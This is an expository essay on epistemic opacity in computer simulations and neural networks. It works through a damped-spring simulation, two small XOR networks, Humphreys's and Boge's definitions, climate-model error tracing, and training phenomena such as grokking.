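# How-opacity and what-opacity in computer simulation and machine learning

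## Simulations, neural networks and two questions about them

In the philosophy of science, a computer model is opaque to a person who does not know everything that matters about how it arrives at its results. The usual starting point is the definition Paul Humphreys gave, with computer simulations in mind, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). Florian Boge later divided the opacity of deep neural networks, the programs behind most of today's artificial intelligence, into two kinds. How-opacity is not knowing how a network learns, and what-opacity is not knowing what it has learned. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to learn about the world from a model or has to decide whether to believe one. Models small enough to work through by hand can show this difference.

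### A spring, a tenth of a second at a time

A computer simulation, in the narrow sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), is a program that uses step-by-step methods to explore how a mathematical model behaves, at least approximately. The model stands for a target system, the part of the world that someone wants to study or predict. Let the target system be a weight on a spring. Someone pulls the weight 1 centimetre from its resting place and lets go, and it swings back and forth, a little less each time because friction slows it. Physicists call this a damped oscillator and describe it with one equation:

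acceleration = −ω²x − γv

Here x is the weight's distance from its rest position and v is its velocity. The first term is the spring's pull back toward rest, which grows with distance. The number ω (omega) sets the frequency of the swing and is larger for a stiffer spring. The second term is friction, which grows with speed, and γ (gamma) sets its strength. If ω = 2 per second, so that a full swing lasts about three seconds, and γ = 0.5 per second, the acceleration is −4x − 0.5v.

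The program divides time into short steps, here a tenth of a second, and treats velocity and acceleration as constant within each step. At every step it adds 0.1 × the velocity to the position and 0.1 × the acceleration to the velocity, then calculates the new acceleration. *Newton's Laws of Dynamics*, in The Feynman Lectures on Physics, presents the same idea that anyone who knows the force law can solve the equations of motion to a close approximation by arithmetic.

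| Time (s) | Position x (cm) | Velocity v (cm/s) | Acceleration (cm/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.4 | −3.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | −0.78 | −3.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.882 | −1.125 | −2.966 |

In the first step the position does not change, because the weight starts at rest, while the velocity falls from 0 to −0.4. In the next step the weight moves by 0.1 × −0.4, to 0.96. This equation has an exact solution, which puts the weight at 0.834 centimetres after 0.3 seconds, so the program is off by about half a millimetre. Steps half as long give 0.856, which is closer. Scientists often use simulation because their equations have no exact solution they could write down, and then they have to judge the size of such errors in other ways.

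Position, velocity, friction and frequency all stand for something about the weight and its spring. For example, γ has to go up if someone sinks the apparatus in oil, and ω has to go up if someone fits a stiffer spring. Only the length of the time step belongs to the method rather than the physical system. The same equation can also describe a chemical whose concentration swings around a baseline, in which case x, γ and ω each stand for something about the chemical system instead.

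### Two networks for one lamp

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists mostly use simulations in fields where they can rely on established theory and known causes. They often use machine learning where nobody knows the causes, so they start from data instead.

Suppose the data come from a stairwell with one lamp and two switches, one at the top and one at the bottom. The lamp is lit when exactly one switch is up, a pattern logicians call "exclusive or". If 1 stands for up or lit and 0 for down or dark, the output is 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

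A neural network is a chain of simple calculations called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. Most layers then apply a non-linear function, such as max(·, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks* calls the last layer the output layer, the earlier ones hidden layers, and each number in a layer's result a unit. The number of layers is the network's depth, which is why the field is called deep learning.

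The lamp needs a hidden layer. Without one, the network computes only a weighted sum plus a constant, so its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) must have the same total as its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The lamp requires one total to be 0 and the other to be 2. Counting every value above a threshold as "lit" fails for the same reason. The university course chapter *Breaking Through* describes the remedy, a hidden layer that moves the inputs into new coordinates, where a single weighted sum can separate them.

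A network with one hidden layer of two units has the form

y = w·max(Wx + b, 0) + c

where x is the pair of switch positions, W a square of four weights, b a pair of biases, w a pair of output weights and c a last constant: nine adjustable numbers in all. Let every entry of W be 1, and let b = (0, −1), w = (1, −2) and c = 0. Written out, the hidden units are h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and h₂ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0), and the output is y = h₁ − 2h₂.

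| Switches (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 (from −1) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

All four answers are right. Since both hidden units work from the total x₁ + x₂, call this the sum network.

Another network of the same shape does equally well:

y = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂ − x₁, 0)

At (0, 0) and (1, 1), both differences are 0, so the output is 0. At (1, 0), the differences are 1 and −1, the −1 becomes 0, and the output is 1. At (0, 1), the differences are −1 and 1, and the output is again 1. We call this the difference network.

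Suppose dimmers replace the switches and both are set halfway, at (0.5, 0.5). In the sum network, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is 1, so it predicts a fully lit lamp. In the difference network, both terms are 0, so it predicts a dark lamp. The sum network's output depends only on the total of the two settings, rising to 1 as the total reaches 1 and falling back to 0 as the total reaches 2. The difference network's output is the distance between the settings. A feature is a property of the data that a model's output depends on in this way. The two networks use different features, even though both are correct in the same four original cases.

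The −2 in the sum network cancels the surplus that builds up in the calculation when both switches are up. Unlike the γ in the spring program, it doesn't correspond to anything in the physical system, such as a wire or a voltage in the stairwell. The inputs and the output mean something only because a person decided that 1 should stand for "up" in the inputs and "lit" in the output.

### Where the weights come from

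Here a person picked the nine numbers. In practice, people choose the network's general plan, such as the number of layers, the number of units in each and the non-linear function, and a learning algorithm sets the weights and biases. In supervised learning, the algorithm works from examples that come with the right answer, called the label. A loss function, often the square of the difference, measures how far the network's output is from the label.

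The usual algorithm is gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that tells how steeply the loss rises or falls as that weight changes. Each weight then moves a little way downhill. In the version that Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out, the rule for one step is

new weight = old weight − ε × (slope of the loss for that weight)

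where ε, the learning rate, is a small number that the researchers choose.

For example, the sum network could start with output weights (1, −1) instead of (1, −2), with everything else held fixed. For the input (1, 1), the hidden units are 2 and 1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1, but the label is 0. The loss is 1, and its slopes are 4 for the first output weight and 2 for the second (twice the error, times the corresponding hidden unit). With ε = 0.1, the weights move to 0.6 and −1.2, which gives the correct output for (1, 1), 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. But the same change lowers the output for (1, 0) from the correct value of 1 to 0.6. A step on that example raises the first weight to 0.68, which raises the output for (1, 1) to 0.16. Over repeated rounds, the corrections shrink and the weights approach (1, −2). A real training run adjusts all nine numbers together, and the slope for each depends on the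 current values of the others.

The loss on the four cases is 0 for both the sum network and the difference network, and so is every slope, so gradient descent that reaches either network stays there. Where a run ends up depends on the starting weights, which people usually draw at random. Researchers normally check a trained network on test data kept out of training, but for this lamp the two networks give the same outputs at all ordinary switch positions, so a test has to include dimmer settings to distinguish them.

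Unsupervised learning uses unlabeled data. Given years of air-pressure maps, an unsupervised algorithm might group together days with similar maps. A meteorologist then has to work out what the days in each group have in common, and whether they form a weather pattern that already has a name.

### How, what, and the wiring in the wall

Two questions about the lamp networks can be answered separately. The first is how a network came about and how it works, which covers how training led from the starting weights to the final ones and how the finished network calculates the lamp's output from the switch settings. The second is what the network has learned from the data, which in this example is either the total of the settings or the distance between them. A complete log of the training run would list every value the nine numbers took, but a reader could go through it without noticing that only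 the total matters. Testing the finished network at (0.5, 0.5), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.1) would strongly suggest this, since the output is 1 each time, but would reveal nothing about the training.

With nine numbers, anyone patient enough can answer both questions from the formula, but this is harder with large models. Emily Sullivan notes in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a network with hundreds of hidden layers can have hundreds of millions of adjustable weights. Humphreys had already observed that most simulations involve computations too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice, and Beisbart (2021) traces philosophers of science's preoccupation with opacity back to him. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies the notion to large language models, where neither users nor engineers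 can follow the steps that lead to an output as it appears.

Boge's contribution was to treat ignorance of the features behind a neural network's success as a separate problem. Stein and Raidl make nearly the same distinction. In their terms, "learning opacity" means that people do not understand how the weights develop during training, and "prediction opacity" means that they do not know which real-world patterns the trained network encodes.

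Summing up Boge's two kinds of opacity as ignorance of a model's inner workings and ignorance of its relation to the world conflates two things that are distinct in the lamp example. Anyone who has followed the arithmetic knows how both networks calculate and which feature each one uses, but neither kind of knowledge explains why the lamp lights. It lights because of how an electrician wired the switches together, and no weight in either network stands for a wire. The arithmetic also cannot settle which network is right about the dimmers, since the actual lamp might glow at half strength and prove both wrong.

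Sullivan makes a general distinction between understanding how a model works and using it to understand a phenomenon. A person can do either without the other. An engineer can learn from the spring program how quickly friction damps the oscillation without knowing how the processor multiplies. A programmer can know every line of the program and still be misled about a particular spring. If the spring's weight drags across a dry table, for instance, friction hardly grows with speed, so the γv term is wrong.

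Sullivan concludes from this distinction that the main obstacle to understanding the world through neural networks is a shortage of scientific evidence connecting the model to its target system, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than the model's complexity or black-box character. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, describes this view as commonly echoed. On Sullivan's view, opening the lamp's switch plates and tracing the wires would improve understanding more than further study of the nine numbers.

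## Humphreys's definition of epistemic opacity

Humphreys published his definition online in 2008 and in print in 2009. By this definition, a process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if it has at least one epistemically relevant element that X does not know at that time. Humphreys doesn't define "epistemically relevant" and notes only that it depends on the kind of process. Roughly, an element is relevant if it bears on whether we should believe the result.

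Humphreys also defines a stronger kind of opacity, which X cannot remove by further study. A process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements of the process. Someone who has seen only the last row of the spring table does not know how the program reached it, but this opacity is not essential, because they could work through the calculation by hand in a few minutes.

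Both notions apply strictly to processes, and for Humphreys code becomes a simulation only when it runs. Equations and algorithms are therefore not opaque in themselves, as San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. A physicist can understand an equation completely and still find a run of it opaque. The plain notion also includes a time because X may learn more later, while the essential notion omits it because X's nature stays the same. Crooked Timber uses time differently, asking whether the person responsible for a decision can follow the steps soon enough for the decision.

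Humphreys's 2004 book, *Extending Ourselves*, uses a single term for all kinds of opacity. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) quotes the book's claim that the relation between a simulation's initial and final states is opaque because people cannot directly inspect and verify most of the steps in between. Humphreys's later paper distinguishes what an agent happens not to know from what the agent cannot know. It also replaces "most steps" with the relevant elements, which have proved the hardest part of the definition to make precise.

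### Why simulations qualify

According to Humphreys, the number and speed of the computations make most processes in computational science essentially opaque to human beings. Beisbart's running example is the British climate model HadCM3. A 400-year run in half-hour steps has about seven million time steps, each of which includes calculations for the whole atmosphere. On one type of processor, a low-resolution version needs about four hours to simulate a single month. If that processor did only a billion operations a second, simulating the month would take about 14 trillion operations. A person who checked one operation a second without sleeping would need more than 450,000 years to check them all.

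Dividing the checking among many people, as mathematicians sometimes do with a very long proof, does not help much. A million checkers would still spend over five months on one simulated month, and none of them would know the whole calculation. Humphreys dates the change to the mid-1940s, when physicists first ran Monte Carlo methods, which calculate with random numbers, on electronic computers. Before then, scientists could not automate the path from theory to application so thoroughly that parts of it became inaccessible to them.

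This opacity comes from the size of the computation rather than from simulation as such. Humphreys mentions that Thomas Schelling's first model of segregation, in which unhappy residents of a chessboard move to free squares, was small enough to work through by hand. The three steps of the spring program were also small enough.

### Is any of this new to philosophy?

Humphreys concludes from opacity that a growing number of sciences now have epistemic authorities that are superior to humans. Philosophers, by contrast, have nearly always treated knowledge as something that humans produce, possess and check. People now have to work out how to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, he says, a problem he calls the anthropocentric predicament.

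Humphreys was replying to Frigg and Reiss, who argue in *The Philosophy of Simulation* that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. They divide the question of whether to trust a simulation into two. The first is whether the computer's answer is close enough to the true solution of the equations, which they consider a matter for mathematicians. The second is whether the equations represent the target system correctly, a serious philosophical question that they say arises equally for models people solve on paper.

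Their main example is a pendulum whose arm has a hinge in the middle. With the hinge blocked, it is an ordinary pendulum, and its equation has an exact solution. With the hinge free, only a computer can approximate the motion. The symbol for the angle between the two halves of the arm stands for that angle in both cases. Finding an exact solution for the free hinge would not change what the model is about.

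Humphreys replies that this covers only what the symbols stand for, while applying a model also means getting results out of it. An exact solution would change a great deal, because it would remove the opacity between the model and its application. The time a calculation takes also matters, since a weather model that needed a million years to run would be useless for prediction, whatever its symbols stood for.

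Frigg and Reiss are right about meaning, and Humphreys's reply does not show that the hinged pendulum's equation represents the pendulum in a new way. He has the better case on checking results, and they concede part of it. They write that when a model with an exact solution fails to fit the data, the fault must lie in its assumptions, unless someone has made a mistake in the algebra. If a simulation fails, the fault may lie in the assumptions, the algorithm or both, and even a simulation that fits the data may do so only because two errors cancel. They recognise this as an old difficulty about testing several assumptions at once, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem, but accept that it is new for the difficulty to arise inside a single model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and denies that the accuracy of the computer's solution is a purely mathematical question, since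 in practice nobody can settle it by mathematics alone.

### Opaque to whom, and how opaque

The definition is relative to a person, so one system can be opaque to some people and not to others. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity on this basis. Opacity is shallow when, for example, a bank's customer does not know why a program rejected a credit card application but the bank could find out. It is standard when the expert analysts do not know either, and deep when they cannot possibly know.

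The definition is easy to stretch to cover everyone. Beisbart suggests reading "opaque", when no person is named, as "opaque to a scientist of average ability". Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, makes the more radical claim that some opacity in simulations and machine learning neither arises from anyone's limits nor changes when those limits do. Philosophers usually explain opacity by lack of skill, bad practice or human nature, but on this view none of these can explain such cases.

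Suppose a stray electrical disturbance flips one digit in a computer's memory during a run and leaves no trace. Nobody will ever know about that element of the process, however clever or fast they are. The run is still opaque to each person under Humphreys's definition, as it should be, but the reason is the missing record rather than the nature of the people. Alvarado's point therefore challenges the usual explanations of opacity more than the definition.

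San Pedro asks whether opacity comes in degrees. A person can learn more of the relevant elements over time, and two people can know different amounts at the same time, although the definition reads like a yes-or-no test. Humphreys leaves it to readers to define "partially" and "fully" opaque. For San Pedro, even essential opacity has degrees, and the person's nature sets a minimum that no amount of effort can reduce.

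San Pedro also argues that scientists can reduce opacity, sometimes to nothing, and illustrates this with a simple pendulum. If θ is its angle from the vertical, L its length and g the strength of gravity, then

angular acceleration = −(g/L) sin θ

San Pedro treats this equation as one for a computer to solve. For small swings, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and replacing sin θ with θ gives an equation with an exact solution, θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t), where θ₀ is the starting angle. Anyone with school mathematics can follow this solution, so a transparent formula replaces an opaque simulation.

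San Pedro answers the objection that the formula is no longer a computer simulation by saying that simulation in the broad sense includes choosing and simplifying the model. However, the simplification overstates the pull of gravity by less than 0.2 percent at 6 degrees but by 57 percent at 90 degrees, so anyone interested in wide swings still needs the original simulation. The example shows that experts can sometimes usefully replace an opaque process with another one, but this does not make the first process less opaque. San Pedro also considers that the expert knowledge may itself be opaque to those who rely on it, in which case the opacity has only moved from the process to the expert knowledge.

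### Which elements are relevant

We can say that someone knows nine-tenths of the relevant elements only if we can count them. Humphreys uses mathematical proof to illustrate why this is difficult. One reader may treat a step as part of the justification, while another may find it too trivial to mention. For example, to prove that two odd numbers have an even sum, we can write them as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1. Their sum is 2a + 2b + 2, which equals 2(a + b + 1), an even number. A beginner may need to see that last rearrangement, which a mathematician would skip. If relevance depends on the reader, the same proof can be opaque to the beginner and transparent to the mathematician.

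This seems right, but Beisbart warns that if relevance depends on what a person cares about, nothing is opaque to someone who does not care. The proof suggests that relevance depends instead on what a person would need to justify the result, whether or not she wants to justify it. The mathematician may skip the step because she could supply it at once if asked, which is not true of a reader who has lost interest.

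Each addition in a simulation is even more trivial than the step in the proof, and a person could check any one of them. But nobody can check them all, and one wrong sum may spoil the result. Beisbart uses this to pose a dilemma for Humphreys. If the elements are large, such as the state of the whole climate model at a given date, they are plainly relevant, but they are also few enough for a scientist to know something about each, so the simulation is not opaque. If the elements are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. A user of a simulation might need to know only a few things about it, just as people rely on telescopes without knowing much about how they work.

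Beisbart accepts a version of this escape. He argues that to know why HadCM3 gave a certain result, a scientist needs to know the starting state, the model's equations, and that the program solves those equations well enough. Tests on problems with known solutions can often make a good case that it does, so this knowledge is not very hard to get.

In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a definition that Beisbart discusses at length. They call a process opaque to people who cannot access and survey all the steps of the justification. Nobody can check the whole of a large simulation by hand, so it remains opaque however one divides it up. They still think that it can yield knowledge, because a reliable method can justify its results. They call this view computational reliabilism.

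Beisbart objects that this captures only one obstacle. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every relevant computation in a run. HadCM3 predicted that the sea would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Susan can confirm that the figure follows from the model, but she may not know what it would have been with a different treatment of clouds, or what in the model would have to change to lower it to 0.32. She knows the steps but doesn't understand how they together produce the result. Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. Humphreys had moved in a similar direction in a 2017 paper with Alvarado on opaque representations.

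Susan's case shows that knowing every step is not enough for understanding. It does not show that Humphreys's definition is wrong, because he set out to define a lack of knowledge. The broader definition also has a drawback, since it groups a run with too many steps to check with a short run that nobody understands, although a faster checker would help only with the first.

### An assumption that is false on purpose

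The relevant fact about a simulation is sometimes the reason for choosing an equation, rather than a step in the computation. Early simulations of the atmosphere broke down after a few weeks of simulated time because errors from dividing space and time into steps built up. In the 1960s the meteorologist Akio Arakawa devised a way of calculating the air's motion, now known as the Arakawa operator, that keeps its total kinetic energy constant. In the real atmosphere, friction turns some of that energy into heat, so the assumption of constant energy is false, but it kept the simulations stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on work by the philosopher Johannes Lenhard, gives the operator as an example of modellers choosing equations partly to cancel errors from the numerical method.

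The spring program has a similar problem on a small scale. Without friction (γ = 0), a real weight would swing 1 centimetre to either side forever. In the program, each 0.1-second step multiplies the energy by 1.04, so after ten seconds the weight swings about 7 centimetres to either side. The arithmetic is correct, but the swing grows because the program treats velocity and acceleration as constant within each step.

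A programmer can fix this by adding friction that the spring does not have. With γ = 0.4, the false friction removes exactly as much energy as the method adds, and the simulated weight swings steadily at almost the right frequency. Arakawa's assumption instead leaves out friction that does exist, but both assumptions are false of the target system and make the simulation behave more like it.

Suppose a colleague who doesn't know the history tries to make the program more accurate by halving the time step. The method's own error shrinks, so the false friction becomes too strong and the swing dies down to less than 0.4 centimetres in ten seconds. The colleague could have checked every sum in both runs and known the value of γ throughout, but still not known why γ had that value.

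This is clearly relevant to whether anyone should believe the result, but it is odd to call it an element of the process, since the computer runs the same way whatever the programmer's reasons were. Yet if "element" doesn't include the reasons behind the steps, a process can be fully transparent to someone who doesn't know the most important fact about it. Including those reasons fits Humphreys's purpose better. It also means that the number of computations only partly explains why simulations are opaque.

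### Tracing errors in climate models

A large climate model contains many such adjustments. Greif quotes a remark in Humphreys's 2004 book that equates transparency with being able to break the path from inputs to outputs into modular steps. In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010), Lenhard and Winsberg argue that doing this is extremely difficult or even impossible for global climate models.

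O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out Lenhard and Winsberg's reasons before criticising them. A climate model consists of sub-models for things such as clouds, oceans and vegetation, but these interact constantly while the model runs, so nobody can tell what each contributed. Modellers also add kludges, inelegant fixes that improve the performance of the current model as a whole. Later parts of the model come to depend on earlier ones, including the kludges, which makes the earlier parts hard to change. Lenhard and Winsberg call this generative entrenchment, a term from the philosopher William Wimsatt. The colleague who halved the time step ran into a very simple case of it. When an entrenched model gets something wrong, they argue, scientists cannot tell how much each sub-model contributed to the error.

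Newman, in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* (2016), attributes the opacity of simulations to developers' failure to follow good software engineering practice rather than to human limits. That may well be true of some kludges, which a comment in the code could have explained. But nobody could check 14 trillion operations by hand, however well the code was written, so the argument doesn't answer Humphreys's original reason. Lenhard (2018), in *Holism or the Erosion of Modularity*, also holds that kludges and parameter tuning are to some extent inevitable in complex simulations.

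O'Loughlin objects that climate scientists do find the sources of errors. At the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, a model produced surface temperatures that were too high when scientists gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the change mainly to the part that produces clouds, which form around particles in the air. In a 1995 comparison of 15 models, some wrongly implied that the ocean carried heat north across much of the Southern Hemisphere. Peter Gleckler and his colleagues suspected that the models' treatment of clouds was the cause. When they replaced the models' figures for the effect of clouds on radiation with observed ones, the implied heat flow was in the right direction.

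Lenhard and Winsberg pointed to large comparison projects in which scientists hoped to explain the differences between models but mostly had to postpone the attempt. O'Loughlin thinks this difficulty may come from the projects themselves. One of them included 31 modelling groups. Their models differed in many unsystematic ways, and the knowledge of how each model was built stayed largely with the team that built it.

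Lenhard and Winsberg could reply that finding the cloud component at fault does not settle how much of the error it caused, since it acts only together with the rest of the model. O'Loughlin answers that the same reply would count against any diagnosis, and there would be no point in looking at evidence from climate science. The examples do refute the claim that errors in these models are untraceable. In them, scientists trace errors by comparing hundreds of runs or substituting observations for part of the output, without having to follow the individual computations that Humphreys said nobody could follow.

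## How-opacity: not knowing how a network learns

Boge defines how-opacity as ignorance of how a neural network automatically changes the function it computes in response to data. Scientists who traced errors in climate models could look up the equations that people had written for those models. People studying a trained network don't have this advantage, because nobody writes the function it computes.

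Boge regards how-opacity as continuous with the opacity of simulations, because both come from the complexity of an algorithm. For a network, that algorithm includes the learning rule. He draws on Jenna Burrell, whose 2016 article on opacity in machine learning many of these philosophers cite. Burrell pointed out that a learning algorithm can be made simple enough to follow almost completely, but is then unlikely to be useful. The training run that moved two output weights of the lamp network toward (1, −2) was simple enough to follow. Training a large network applies the same rule to far more weights at once.

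### Two senses of "how"

Boge's definition of how-opacity concerns how training shaped a network. This is easily confused with how the trained network gets from an input to an output. Yet Boge leads up to his definition with adversarial examples, which are puzzles about a finished network. These are images with changes too small for people to notice that make a trained network badly misidentify them.

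Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, which helps to separate the two questions. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. A person can have any one of these without the others. Each applies both to training and to the trained network, as the lamp network shows.

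| Transparency | Of the training | Of the trained sum network |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Gradient descent on the squared error | The output rises to 1 as the total of the settings reaches 1, then falls back to 0 |
| Structural | How the code calculates nine slopes and moves the weights | How the nine numbers produce the rise and fall |
| Run | The starting weights, order of examples and rounding errors in one training run | The settings and rounding errors in one prediction |

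Creel says in a note that functional transparency covers both the algorithm that guides learning and the one the network learns, and she invites others to subdivide it. Someone with all the weights of an image classifier could trace each unit's response to a picture and predict the label, but still might not see why the network gets the picture right or how much each unit contributed. She therefore holds that large networks lack functional transparency. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, thinks they lack structural transparency too, since nobody can tell how the weights carry out an algorithm that hasn't been identified.

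Boge allows that how-opacity may involve all three kinds, but takes functional transparency to be the main target of explainable AI, the field that tries to make such models understandable. This is an odd target for training, because the researchers chose gradient descent and can write its rule on one line, so they already know which algorithm the training carries out. What they lack is closer to structural transparency, which for Creel requires both reading the code and understanding how its steps together bring about the result. Functional transparency makes more sense as a goal for the trained network, but it would then address a different kind of ignorance from the one in Boge's definition.

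Burrell instead classifies opacity by its source, as Facchini and Termine report in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*. It can come from the secrecy of companies or states, from people's lack of technical skill, or from the way algorithms work at the scale of real applications. Facchini and Termine also separate the training data, the training procedure and the learned model, any of which may be opaque while the others are not. For example, a company might publish a model's weights but keep its data secret. If the data came from the open web, it may be practically impossible for anyone, including the company, to work out later which data influenced the training.

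Publication removes the opacity caused by secrecy, and education removes the kind caused by lack of skill. But an engineer with every file and every relevant skill still faces the opacity caused by scale, which is the kind Boge and Creel have in mind.

### Training as a complex system

Stein and Raidl ask why even this engineer does not understand the training. They treat training as a dynamical system, a mathematical model of how something changes over time. The weights at any moment are the system's state, the learning rule produces the next state, and the training data are the environment. They argue that training shares three properties with complex natural systems, such as populations of predators and prey, and that each property makes training harder to understand.

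One is sensitivity to the starting point. Biologists model population size with a formula in which, for one growth rate, the next value of x is 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.51, the formula gives 0.530 after ten rounds, but starting from 0.52 it gives 0.996. For networks, Stein and Raidl cite experiments on how researchers draw the random starting weights. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio found that changing only the range of those weights could change the test error by up to 12 percentage points. Kaiming He and colleagues found that a network learned with one spread of starting weights but failed to learn with another.

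The lamp network shows how a bad start can stall training. Suppose all the weights into its hidden units start at 1 and both biases at −3. The totals are then negative at all four switch positions, so both units output 0, and small changes to their weights don't change that output. Every slope is 0 except the one for the constant c, so training changes only c, which settles at about 0.5. The network then predicts a half-lit lamp for every setting and improves no further.

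Unlike meteorologists, who cannot measure the atmosphere exactly, engineers know a network's starting weights exactly. Stein and Raidl therefore say the difficulty lies in gaining what Lenhard calls pragmatic understanding, the ability to foresee a system's characteristic behaviour without exact calculation and to control it. Engineers have few principles for choosing starting weights and often have to guess.

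Stein and Raidl's evidence concerns ways of drawing the weights, and they concede that their case depends on what counts as a small change. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested small changes to the weights themselves. They copied a partly trained network, altered one copy slightly, and continued training both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, altering a single weight was enough to make the copies reach different solutions.

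To tell whether two solutions really differed, they blended the two sets of weights in various proportions and checked whether the loss rose in between. The loss does rise for an equal blend of the sum network and the difference network. Each network is right in all four cases, but the blend outputs −0.25 for (0, 1), where the lamp is lit, and 0.75 for (1, 1), where it is dark.

The effect faded quickly as training went on, and the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, as it would in a textbook chaotic system. Kwok and colleagues also trained the copies until they performed about equally well. A network's final weights can therefore be very hard to predict even when its performance is not.

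The next property is feedback. The slope for each weight depends on the other weights, so every update changes the slopes for the next one. Stein and Raidl say that feedback in nature often prevents scientists from finding a formula for how a system's parts will develop. They suggest that it may do the same for realistic networks, which forces researchers to run experiments and generalise from them. On the well-known weaknesses of those experiments, they cite Herrmann and colleagues, who found that researchers often design experiments that favour the result they hope for, define key concepts poorly and rely on statistical tests whose assumptions rarely hold. Some results have not been reproducible.

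There is no formula for the learned weights because training combines feedback with non-linear functions such as max(·, 0). Feedback alone cannot explain this. If a model is just a weighted sum of its inputs, gradient descent on the squared error has the same feedback, but mathematicians can still write down the weights after any number of steps.

The last property is sensitivity to the training data, including their order. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. They started with easy cases (squares, circles and equilateral triangles), and the network's later performance on new shapes depended on when they switched to the harder ones. Koh and Liang altered one training image too slightly for anyone to see, and this flipped a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

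Stein and Raidl acknowledge that a network must respond to its data in order to learn, so sensitivity is not in itself a defect. They argue that experts often cannot foresee its effects. Koh and Liang's result only partly supports this. Looking at the images would not have warned anyone, but the researchers had designed the alteration to mislead the network, so they could find its effect by calculation.

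### A complete log and a late surprise

Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity is not merely a lack of access, because some puzzles would remain even if an engineer recorded every weight after every update, together with all the data and code. One is benign overfitting, in which a network fits even the errors in its training data and still predicts new cases well. Another is grokking, in which a network starts to generalise, or get new cases right, long after it has mastered its training examples.

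In 2022, Power and colleagues described grokking in networks learning arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. A network soon gets every training example right but fails on new ones. Much later, it starts getting the new ones right, although the training loss has barely changed. The training log would show when this happened, but not why it took so long. Researchers have since worked out the method that such networks end up using, but *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) still treats the length of the delay as an open question.

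Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, showed that the delay can arise in a much simpler model, ridge regression. The model is a weighted sum of fixed features, trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They proved that with enough features and examples, the model fits its training data early, keeps failing on new cases for a long time, and eventually gets them right. They call this the first proof to cover all three stages.

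A model with two weights is enough to show the idea. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, let the right answer always be 0, and start both weights at 1. The only training example is (1, 0), where the output is w₁. If the loss is half the squared error, the learning rate 0.1 and the weight-decay setting 0.001, then each step multiplies w₁ by 0.8999 and w₂ by 0.9999. After 44 steps w₁ is below 0.01, so the output for the training example is almost exactly right. For the new case (0, 1) the output is w₂, which no training example affects. Only weight decay reduces w₂, which takes about 46,000 steps to fall below 0.01. Halving the weight decay doubles the number of steps, and without weight decay the model never learns the new case.

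The improvement in this example is late but gradual. It would look much more abrupt on the logarithmic time axis commonly used to plot grokking. For ridge regression in general, Xu and colleagues give a minimum length for the delay in terms of the training settings, and show that a small enough weight decay can make the delay arbitrarily long. They conclude that grokking results from particular training conditions rather than an inherent failing of deep learning.

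This is a real explanation, since an engineer can use it to decide which setting to change and predict what will happen. The theory has not yet been proved for neural networks, although Xu and colleagues' experiments on them match it qualitatively. Their model also uses features fixed in advance, whereas several rival accounts attribute grokking to a late change in the features a network uses. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes a demonstration of grokking without weight decay, so the slow shrinking of leftover weights cannot be the only cause.

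Sometimes the cause lies in the machine's arithmetic. Xu and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Prieto and colleagues, who blamed rounding errors for the absence of grokking in networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty. Such a cause can't be found by reading the learning rule on paper, and finding it requires what Creel calls run transparency.

### How much of it is irreducible?

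Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity in machine learning may be irreducible, because removing the three properties would fundamentally change how networks learn. They add that learning opacity is not due to cognitive limitations.

The second claim fits badly with their use of pragmatic understanding, which is about what a person can foresee without exact calculation and so depends on the person. Someone who could survey millions of interacting weights as easily as we survey two might foresee much more.

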